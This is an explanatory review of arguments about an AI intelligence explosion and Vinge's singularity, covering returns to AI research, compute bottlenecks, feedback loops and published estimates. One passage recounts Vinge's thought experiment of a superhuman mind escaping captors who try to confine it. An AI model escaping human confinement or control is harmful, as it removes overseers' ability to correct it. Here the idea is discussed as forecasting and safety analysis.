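Machines can therefore keep building better machines forever without an explosion. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply after what he called the crossover, the point at which the system contributes much of the work. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group, he concluded that a fast or medium takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. The guide's writer did not think the argument succeeded.

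According to Thorstad, a machine in Bostrom's model takes 7.5 months to become twice as intelligent. By 17.9 months it is a thousand times as intelligent as at the start, and the curve goes vertical at 18. These figures follow if human effort alone would double the machine's intelligence every 18 months, and the machine adds its own effort, which initially equals the human effort and then grows with the machine's intelligence. The figures also depend on recalcitrance continuing to fall, as in the last row of the table.

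Bostrom cited Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as evidence of falling recalcitrance. If roughly constant effort keeps doubling a quantity, each unit of improvement must require less effort than the last. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant, because the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. He also denies that computers became more intelligent in proportion to their number of transistors, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

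The chip figures alone do not support that conclusion. The effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold, but recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit. Doubling every two years over those 43 years multiplies capacity by about three million, so the last doubling added over a million times as many units as the first, for eighteen times the effort. Measured in hardware, recalcitrance therefore fell nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's case depends on his other claim, that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware.

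Bostrom also mentions sources of quick improvement, such as better hardware and larger collections of text to learn from. Thorstad finds these plausible but too limited to sustain an explosion. A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* similarly argued that a stock of unused hardware or text gives a single boost, and that developers had probably used it up already.

### The fixed-point objection

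Another objection is that a closed system which improves itself may settle at a fixed point, a state that further rounds no longer change. For example, taking square roots repeatedly, starting from 100, gives 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and so on towards 1, which is its own square root. Any other positive starting number also leads towards 1.

An example closer to AI is a compiler, a program that translates what programmers write into instructions for the machine. A good one also makes those instructions run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can make itself faster. Suppose the first round doubles its speed, the second multiplies it by 1.3 and the third by 1.1. The compiler is then 2.86 times as fast as at the start, and there is little left to gain. The gains must run out eventually, because on a given computer there is a fastest possible way to do any given task.

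Repetition does not always lead to a fixed point, however. If every round made a system 1.3 times as good, growth would never stop, even if the system were completely closed. The table compares this case with the compiler, assuming the compiler's later gains keep shrinking at about the same rate (1.03, 1.01 and so on). The middle column shows gains that shrink more slowly (2, 1.5, 1.33, 1.25 and so on).

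| Rounds | Compiler | Slowly shrinking gains | Constant gain of 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 11 | 14 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 51 | About 500,000 |

After two rounds, the system with the constant gain is behind the other two. In the middle column, the gains get smaller every round but the total has no upper limit, so diminishing returns alone do not imply a ceiling.

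In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Francis Heylighen objected to Chalmers that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system, because it comes from constant interaction with the outside world through senses and movement. He therefore expects superhuman intelligence only from the global brain. He also suggested that a lack of values might slow an explosion until it converged. Chalmers replied that designers could give an AI system a body and surroundings, or simulate both, and that the worry about values doesn't apply to a system in a rich environment.

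This reply is stronger now than when he made it, because present AI systems take in information from outside themselves. They learn from enormous amounts of data that people produced, use tools such as search engines, and can write a program, run it and see whether it works. A system that tests a new training method gets information that its own code didn't contain. Yudkowsky had likewise rejected definitions of self-improvement that assume an isolated machine, since a real one could earn money and buy more computing time. Heylighen's objection still counts against the idea that an isolated program could become superintelligent by rewriting itself. A system that can draw on the outside world has no obvious fixed point, but gathering data and running experiments take time and money.

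### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may reach human-level intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would keep growing at an accelerating rate until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to expect a slowdown.

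One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Thorstad argues that the problems themselves become harder, so replacing human researchers with machines would not help.

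The evidence for the trend is good, but it comes from research, such as the search for new drugs, whose results did not make the researchers any cleverer. In an intelligence explosion, the problem and the researcher would both change, and the outcome would depend on which changed faster. The chip figures suggest that if chips had done the research on chips, they could have supplied the eighteenfold increase in effort with research output that grew only as the fifth root of their capacity. This calculation ignores the cost of factories, and nobody knows whether research output would have grown even that fast.

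Bottlenecks are a more serious problem for a rapid explosion. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. A design cycle of 100 days would still take 10, even if the machines did all the thinking in an instant. Thorstad mentions mining, power generation and the construction of chip plants as work that nobody can make thousands of times faster overnight. He writes at one point that a single bottleneck would be enough to slow growth, and later that it would be enough to halt an explosion, but his arithmetic supports only the first claim. Progress at ten times the present rate would be slow compared with a vertical growth curve but very fast by most other standards.

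A bottleneck may also be temporary. Yudkowsky points out that an intelligent agent looks for ways around whatever is holding it up, whereas uranium bricks in a reactor do not try to push the control rod back out. If chip plants were the constraint, machines would have good reason to look for algorithms that needed fewer chips, though they might not find any.

Physical limits will eventually matter. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that tightly packed circuits overheat, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics sets a limit but sees little reason to think human intelligence is near it. A distant limit would not prevent an explosion. Thorstad's evidence also concerns only one way of making chips, and a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

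### Measured performance and intelligence

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence does not increase in proportion to computing power. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would claim that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. If intelligence behaves the same way, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow much faster than exponentially.

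The chess result depends partly on the scale, which is the Elo rating. A given difference in Elo points always means the same expected score. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to score about ten points for each point the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead about a hundred. If a player's Elo rises steadily, this ratio therefore rises exponentially against a fixed opponent. Neither Elo nor the ratio measures how much better a machine has become at designing machines, which is what the proportionality thesis is about.

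Hardware is also only one source of progress. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, with a later program, Deep Rybka 3, which was rated about 500 points higher but used only about a fifth of the computing power. Most of the difference must have come from better software. The hardware figures don't include such improvements, and software is what an AI researcher could change most quickly.

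### Reasons the machines might not be built

Even if the gains held up, somebody would still have to build the machines. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely obstacle to an explosion, ahead of shrinking returns or a shortage of resources. Governments might ban the research, or the machines might decline to create successors, perhaps because their designers had made them that way. When he raised the idea of a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not try one, for fear that another country would build the machines first.

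Yudkowsky prefers to ask first how fast a machine could improve itself if it tried, leaving aside whether it would choose to. Greater ability makes almost any goal easier to achieve, so he expects most machines to try to improve unless someone designs them not to. If a machine could improve only slowly even when it tried, nobody would need to restrain it.

Chalmers and Yudkowsky give good reasons to think that a machine better than its designers could make some further progress. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect the gains to shrink, but the table shows that shrinking gains can add up to a ceiling of three times the starting level or to growth without limit. How fast they shrink in AI research is an empirical question that depends on how much additional progress each increase in research effort brings.

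## How strong the returns to AI research would have to be

To describe how quickly research gets harder, economists use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for technology in general. Researchers now apply it to AI. They write A for software efficiency, roughly the amount of useful AI work that a given amount of computing power can do, and R for research effort:

growth rate of A = c × R<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

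The constant c only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. It is normally below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

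Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. If a laboratory doubles its research effort, efficiency grows about 1.52 times as fast. Once efficiency has doubled, the same effort makes it grow only 0.71 times as fast as before. A laboratory staffed by people therefore has to keep hiring to maintain its rate of progress.

Good's loop starts when AI systems do the research. With the same chips, doubling A lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers, so R doubles whenever A does. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 1.52, and doubling A multiplies it by 0.71. Together they multiply it by 1.07, so progress accelerates. More generally, because R grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises with A only if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this condition as r = λ/β > 1.

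The returns parameter r is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, so it can be estimated. If research effort grows and efficiency still improves at a steady rate, the effects of growth in R and A must cancel out, so λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. This makes r the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if effort doubles every year and efficiency quadruples, r is 2.

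### What r means for the pace of progress

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that AI software has recently doubled in efficiency about every three months. In the table, the first doubling takes that long and β stays at 0.5.

| Gain in efficiency | λ = 0.6, r = 1.2 | λ = 0.5, r = 1 | λ = 0.4, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-fold (10 doublings) | 22 months | 30 months | 42 months |
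| Million-fold (20 doublings) | 34 months | 60 months | 125 months |
| Billion-fold (30 doublings) | 39 months | 90 months | 293 months |
| Trillion-fold (40 doublings) | 42 months | 120 months | 627 months |
| Infinite | 45 months | Never | Never |

When r is 1.2, each doubling takes about 93 percent as long as the last, so a trillion-fold gain takes three and a half years and the whole infinite series takes about 45 months. When r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 7 percent longer than the last. Progress never stops, but the same trillion-fold gain takes 52 years.

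The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the last, and the whole series takes about 88 months. The starting speed also matters. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expect this to speed up software progress immediately by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8. An eightfold increase would shorten the first doubling from three months to about 11 days, and the 45-month total to less than six months.

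When r is 1.2, nothing in the equation stops the acceleration, so any limit must come from outside it. One such limit is training time. The fortieth doubling would take about six days, but training a new leading model takes about three months, according to *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025). AI researchers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training, and some ways of improving AI, such as fine-tuning an existing model, take much less time.

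The other obstacle is the limit on how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient after AI takes over the research. They base this range partly on comparing AI training with the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime of learning, and they admit that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

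They also assume that r falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and software can improve ten-billion-fold, which is about 33 doublings, r drops below 1 after only six doublings. Progress would accelerate until software was about 64 times as efficient, then slow down. The steady decline is a guess, but the example shows that progress could stop accelerating long before software came near any physical limit.

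### Three feedback loops

Better software is only one way for AI to improve AI. In a paper for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops. The percentages are their rough odds that each loop, once AI runs all of it, would be strong enough by itself to make progress accelerate.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Odds of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
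| Software | Improves algorithms, training data and ways of using models | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and better ways to make them | Many months to adapt factories and build up a stock of new chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Robots mine materials, and build and run chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% |

These loops allow three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop. An AI-technology explosion needs better software and better chips together, and Davidson and colleagues estimate a 75 percent chance that this combination would accelerate. A full-stack explosion also needs chip production, and they estimate a 90 percent chance that it would accelerate. All these estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

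The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because it depends least on new ideas. If robots can build everything that robots and chip factories require, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build. This gives one doubling of output for each doubling of input, and any improvement in robot design raises that figure above 1. Scarce raw materials could lower it again, though Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past.

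Research on computer hardware has had unusually high returns, with each doubling of research producing about five doublings in the computing power that a dollar buys. Thorstad's figures for Moore's law give a similar ratio, with about 21 doublings in the number of transistors for about four doublings of research effort. Davidson and colleagues expect a lower ratio in future, because AI would at first contribute only cognitive work and chips are approaching physical limits, but they think the ratio would probably still exceed 1.

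"Acceleration" means only that each advance arrives sooner than the last. A robot workforce that took five years to double, then four and a half, would be accelerating but would look like an ordinary industrial boom for a decade or more. The software loop is the only one of the three that could plausibly transform AI within months. Davidson and colleagues also expect AI to take it over first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can observe and record their own engineers. Chip design relies more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

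The loops can also reinforce each other. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which can train better AI or run more AI researchers. Tom Cunningham and colleagues show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that progress accelerates if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.8 is too weak to accelerate progress by itself, but progress would accelerate if the loops that run through money and chips added just over 0.2. Evidence against a software explosion therefore doesn't count against the slower kinds.

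The kind of explosion would also affect who benefits. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would probably begin in the United States and concentrate power in the owners of AI chips and algorithms. A full-stack explosion would spread power across more of industry and be more likely to involve China and the Gulf states.

### Published estimates of r

Tadepalli collects the published estimates of r for AI software. Three come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, where Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs and Ho and Whitfill (2025) studied language models and computer vision. Eth and Davidson (2025), writing for Forethought, compared the growth of research input with how quickly efficiency had doubled in several areas of AI.

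| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | None given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running and training models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

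Most of these ranges include values above and below 1, so they are compatible with either an explosion or a slowdown. The estimate for language models is the most relevant to current AI, and its range lies just above 1. But it covers a period when computing power was growing quickly, whereas in a pure software explosion computing power would stay the same.

Davidson and Houlden try to correct for this and other differences. They start with what they consider the best data, an Epoch analysis of computer vision in which training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then make five adjustments:

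1. More efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models, which doubles r to 2.8.
2. Improvements after the main training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning, raise it to about 4.
3. Computing power for experiments would no longer be growing, which lowers it to about 3.
4. Researchers would no longer get larger machines, each with its own easy discoveries. This lowers r to 1.7.
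5. Returns will probably have worsened by the time AI can do all the research, which lowers it to 1.2.

The adjustments are sensible, but each is much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. The first relies on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without that adjustment, the other four would lower r to about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden then allow for a factor-of-three error in either direction. Their estimate of a roughly 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate follows almost entirely from that range and the central guess of 1.2.

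Tadepalli uses more recent data and fewer adjustments. His main source is how fast the price of using openly available models to get a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions has fallen, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. He combines this with three estimates of training efficiency and concludes that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year. The staff of leading AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year, so his estimate of r is just above 1. But the two growth rates cover different periods, and a small change in either could push the estimate below 1.

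### Whether a shortage of computing power would block the loop

AI researchers need ideas, but they also need chips to run experiments. If a laboratory had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, each researcher would have a thousandth as much computing power as before. Whether this would stop a software explosion depends on the extent to which better thinking can replace experiments.

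The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a firm that minimises its costs will use σ percent more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power, perhaps by choosing their experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. When σ is below 1, extra researchers can contribute only a limited amount without more computing power. For example, if σ is 0.5 and both inputs start out equally important, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double effective research effort.

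Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for the loop. If σ is above 1, λ must still be larger than β. If σ is exactly 1, λ is first multiplied by the weight of thinking in research. Davidson and Houlden assume this case and set the weight at one half. That would cut r from 1.2 to 0.6 in the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, although their own estimate of 1.2 already includes this reduction.

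If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, so that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. A constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They estimated σ from the choices of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of the same model. The first version compares researchers with raw computing power. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages during this period, and the companies increased their computing power per employee by a larger factor than the relative price fell. This gives a σ of 2.58, so a shortage of chips would not block the loop.

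The second version counts experiments at nearly the scale of the largest current models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, as one would expect if their researchers needed large experiments. This version estimates σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

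The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of what each company used for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is especially damaging to the second version, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same year, in which OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10 percent for final training runs. The size of the ratio does not affect σ as long as the ratio is constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

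The first version's result also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but σ is now below 1, so by their own condition research effort would have a ceiling. That ceiling might be very high. If thinking and computing power started out equally important, research effort could still grow about 300-fold.

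Much of the disagreement is about whether AI could learn more than people do from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume that it could not. But if people needed a test at a hundredth of full size to predict how a new method would work, and AI systems needed one at only a thousandth, the same chips would support ten times as many useful experiments. There is some evidence that researchers can cope with less computing power. According to Davidson and Houlden, human researchers interviewed for the forecast AI 2027 thought that working with a tenth of their computing power would slow them down by only 40 percent. But these were guesses about a much milder shortage than large numbers of AI systems doing research would face.

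Training needs chips too, and some new algorithms are useful only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which a model's capability equals its training compute multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or the training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute stays at 100, improving the algorithms from 1 to 100 raises capability from 100 to 10,000. Further improvement has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips. In that case, past growth in efficiency would be a poor guide to what AI researchers could achieve with a constant supply of chips.

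### The strength of the loop before full automation

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies once AI does all the research, which it did not do in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much a slightly better AI system speeds up the research that leads to the next one. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

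Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which they set at 1 because software efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of efficiency on ability, which is roughly 6.5 points on the index each time efficiency is multiplied by about 2.7. The third is the proportional gain in research productivity from each extra point. Nobody has measured it directly, so they calculate the value it would have to exceed, 1/6.5 or about 15 percent.

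They then compare this threshold with experience. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Engineers at Anthropic later reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this figure is very likely too high, but even if it is right, it amounts to a gain of only about 9 percent a point. A gain of 15 percent a point would have made the engineers nearly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it is getting stronger and could pass the threshold soon.

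This conclusion depends heavily on the first number, the tripling of efficiency each year, which refers to the main stage of training. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent a point would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

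Tadepalli also drops the assumption of full automation, and finds that an explosion needs two kinds of progress. AI must become able to do more of the tasks in AI research (capability), and do them with less computing power (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the work faster and faster, but the tasks left to people still hold back the research. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the total supply of AI labour hardly grows.

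He estimates capability using the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He calculates that each time this length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. At this rate, capability progresses more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. Efficiency is only 7 percent above its threshold, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

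Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for the inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The simulations also leave out the computing power needed for experiments, so a shortage could prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold.

Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that the loop is still too weak, because his conditions concern where AI research would end up if current trends continued, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength so far. Both calculations are very sensitive to how fast efficiency improves. The estimates Tadepalli uses range from an improvement of about 9 percent a year to more than a tripling each year. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty in his simulations,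 more than all the other inputs combined.

A loop might pass the threshold only for a while, until the parts of the work that AI can't improve become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can easily check its results, so they think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in programming, mathematics and similar work than in AI's abilities as a whole.

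## Vinge's singularity as a limit to prediction

In his 1993 essay, Vinge defines the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which people must discard their old models of the future. This could happen even if AI research never sustained its own acceleration. If a laboratory built one superhuman machine that never managed to design a better one, it would have brought about Vinge's singularity without Good's intelligence explosion.

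Vinge expected a rapid chain of successors. He estimated that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can test ideas in their heads, while natural selection has to try each change in the world. He argued that machines running such simulations even faster would differ from people as much as people differ from other animals. The comparison makes rapid progress plausible, but it does not show that nobody could foresee the results.

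The idea that prediction would fail came partly from science fiction. Writers who tried to work out in detail what technology might do had once set galactic empires millions of years in the future. According to Vinge, they increasingly found that their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future, which he calls "an opaque wall across the future". Their difficulty is weak evidence that forecasting would fail, because novelists, unlike forecasters, need characters whom readers can understand.

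Replying to critics in 1998, Vinge said he chose the word "singularity" by analogy with general relativity. In that theory, it marks a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He did not mean that anything would become infinite, and he thought this implication was probably the term's greatest weakness. Arguments about whether a growth curve becomes vertical therefore don't settle whether he was right.

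### Routes to a superhuman mind

In 1993, Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, networks together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biology. Having several routes made him more confident that one would succeed. His article *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, added a fifth. Gizmodo reports that he thought any of them could succeed by 2030.

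| Scenario | What becomes superhuman |
|---|---|
| AI | A computer |
| Intelligence amplification | A person closely linked to a computer |
| Biomedical | A person with an improved brain |
| Internet | Humanity with its networks, computers and databases |
| Digital Gaia | The network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects |

Vinge later added the Digital Gaia scenario. Unlike in the Internet scenario, an early version of the global brain, people need not be part of the superhuman system. He had hinted at this idea in 1993, when he wrote that with enough networked devices it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly awakened".

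Intelligence amplification means raising human ability with tools, interfaces or biology rather than building a separate machine mind. In the 1993 essay, Vinge used the term for networks and interfaces together, and thought they very likely offered a much easier road than AI alone. He argued that human beings already embody solutions to the hardest problems, so building on human abilities should be easier than working out what people are and then making machines that are all of that. He also thought the process had begun without most of its developers noticing. He wrote that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

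He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and group software whose designers would treat the group as one organism. He also considered direct links to the brain. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would help stroke patients who otherwise have to pick words from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Adding new pathways to an adult brain would be harder still, so he suggested experiments in which animal embryos developed with the connections in place.

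These examples suggest that amplification is easy to start but may be hard to continue. A better computer improves a person's work immediately, but the person still has to understand what the computer produces, and the brain takes in information at a limited rate. In 1998, Vinge accepted that amplification might develop slowly, though he thought it could become explosive later.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he could not show that it was. He wrote that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and that people have evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign.

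### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that is superhuman only in its speed. He introduces it while arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman devices and use their results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely find a way out after a few years of planning, which would last only a minute or two for the captors. Three weeks of outside time would feel to such a mind like more than 57,000 years, so it is not surprising that Vinge also expected it to burn out within a few weeks.

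Strong superhumanity is a difference in the quality of thought. To explain it, Vinge imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in about nine hours, presumably without gaining any human insight.

The claim that the future becomes unknowable depends mostly on the strong form of superhuman intelligence. People could follow the thoughts of a fast human mind if they had enough time, although in practice nobody could check 57,000 years of work in three weeks. A strongly superhuman mind might use concepts that people could never grasp. Vinge finds such a mind hard to describe, but he expects it to exchange information far faster than speech allows, and to copy and merge parts of itself. He thinks good and evil would be the wrong terms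 for such a world, because they assume separate, unchanging minds connected only by slow links.

The dog example is a good argument that speed cannot make up for every missing ability, but it doesn't show that there is a level of intelligence as far above people as people are above dogs. It also casts doubt on Vinge's dates, which he based on the growth of computing power, because more computing power might only make existing kinds of mind faster.

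### The dates and the signs of failure

In March 1993, Vinge presented his essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium and predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

The dates depend on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In August 1992, the computer company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons were far more powerful than most people believed, in which case computers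 might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubled every two years, the smaller gap would close in about 20 years and the larger one in about 66.

Vinge's range is nearly the same as Moravec's, though he doesn't say he took it from there. This is odd, because Vinge also expected that the software would need many false starts and that self-aware machines would therefore arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His range leaves almost no extra time for the software after hardware matches the brain.

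Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. If the brain was vastly more powerful than most estimates, or if machines could not think at all, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed for further improvements. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he allowed that simple, large structures such as memory chips might keep improving while other hardware stalled.

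The transistor counts that Thorstad cites did not level off in this way. This removes one reason to think that Vinge was wrong, but hardware can improve without anyone learning how to make it intelligent.

By 1998, Vinge thought software was the most likely obstacle. He offered "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If this were true, each thousandfold increase in hardware power would add only the same fixed amount to that maximum. He did not claim it was true and admitted that he had not said how to measure effectiveness.

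Vinge thought a string of failed software projects would be an ambiguous sign, because some large projects would fail even on the way to a singularity. He preferred to watch how people built the largest systems. If they kept to conventional, deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to methods more like biology, whose results nobody could fully predict, he thought the singularity was probably coming. Machine learning fits this second description fairly well, since engineers do not program a system's behaviour line by line. Vinge also considered lasting unemployment caused by technology a sign that the singularity was approaching, as long as the jobs had disappeared rather than moved to other industries.

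In one of the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Vinge ranked the possibilities, though he called betting on them "really foolish". The first was a very sudden transition through networks of small devices. The second was that no singularity would occur, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software. Intelligence amplification, which he had considered the easier road in 1993, tied for third with a gentle transition in which humanity and its machines gradually become one organism. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he still considered the singularity far from certain, but thought it the most likely non-catastrophic future.

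### The 1998 debate

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it properly. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week discussion followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. Good was invited but did not contribute.

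Vinge was used to hearing that machines would never match people. Most of these critics accepted that machines might, but objected to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He had compared people trying to understand such minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. The post *Incomprehensible Minds* took a similar view. It proposed imagining a "zoo of possible minds" based on what people know about human, animal and computer minds, then working out when someone could build each kind, who would want to, and which kinds selection would favour.

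Hal Finney, a programmer, argued that even insects can predict people in the ways that matter to the insects. A butterfly knows nothing of human motives, but it avoids large animals, including some people who would try to catch it. Lice and cockroaches thrive around people. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts.

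This is a good answer to the claim that nothing is knowable, but it is not very reassuring. The butterfly's rule works against a child with a net because a child resembles the large animals the butterfly's ancestors had to avoid. The rule does not help it predict insecticide or a plan to build houses on the meadow. Simple predictions about a superhuman mind could fail in the same way if it did something unprecedented.

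Physics puts firmer limits on what a superhuman mind could do. Vinge had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be achieved after the singularity. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist, persuaded him that some clear goals would remain impossible. Sending a signal faster than light is probably one of them, and people can predict that a superhuman mind will fail at this without understanding how it thinks.

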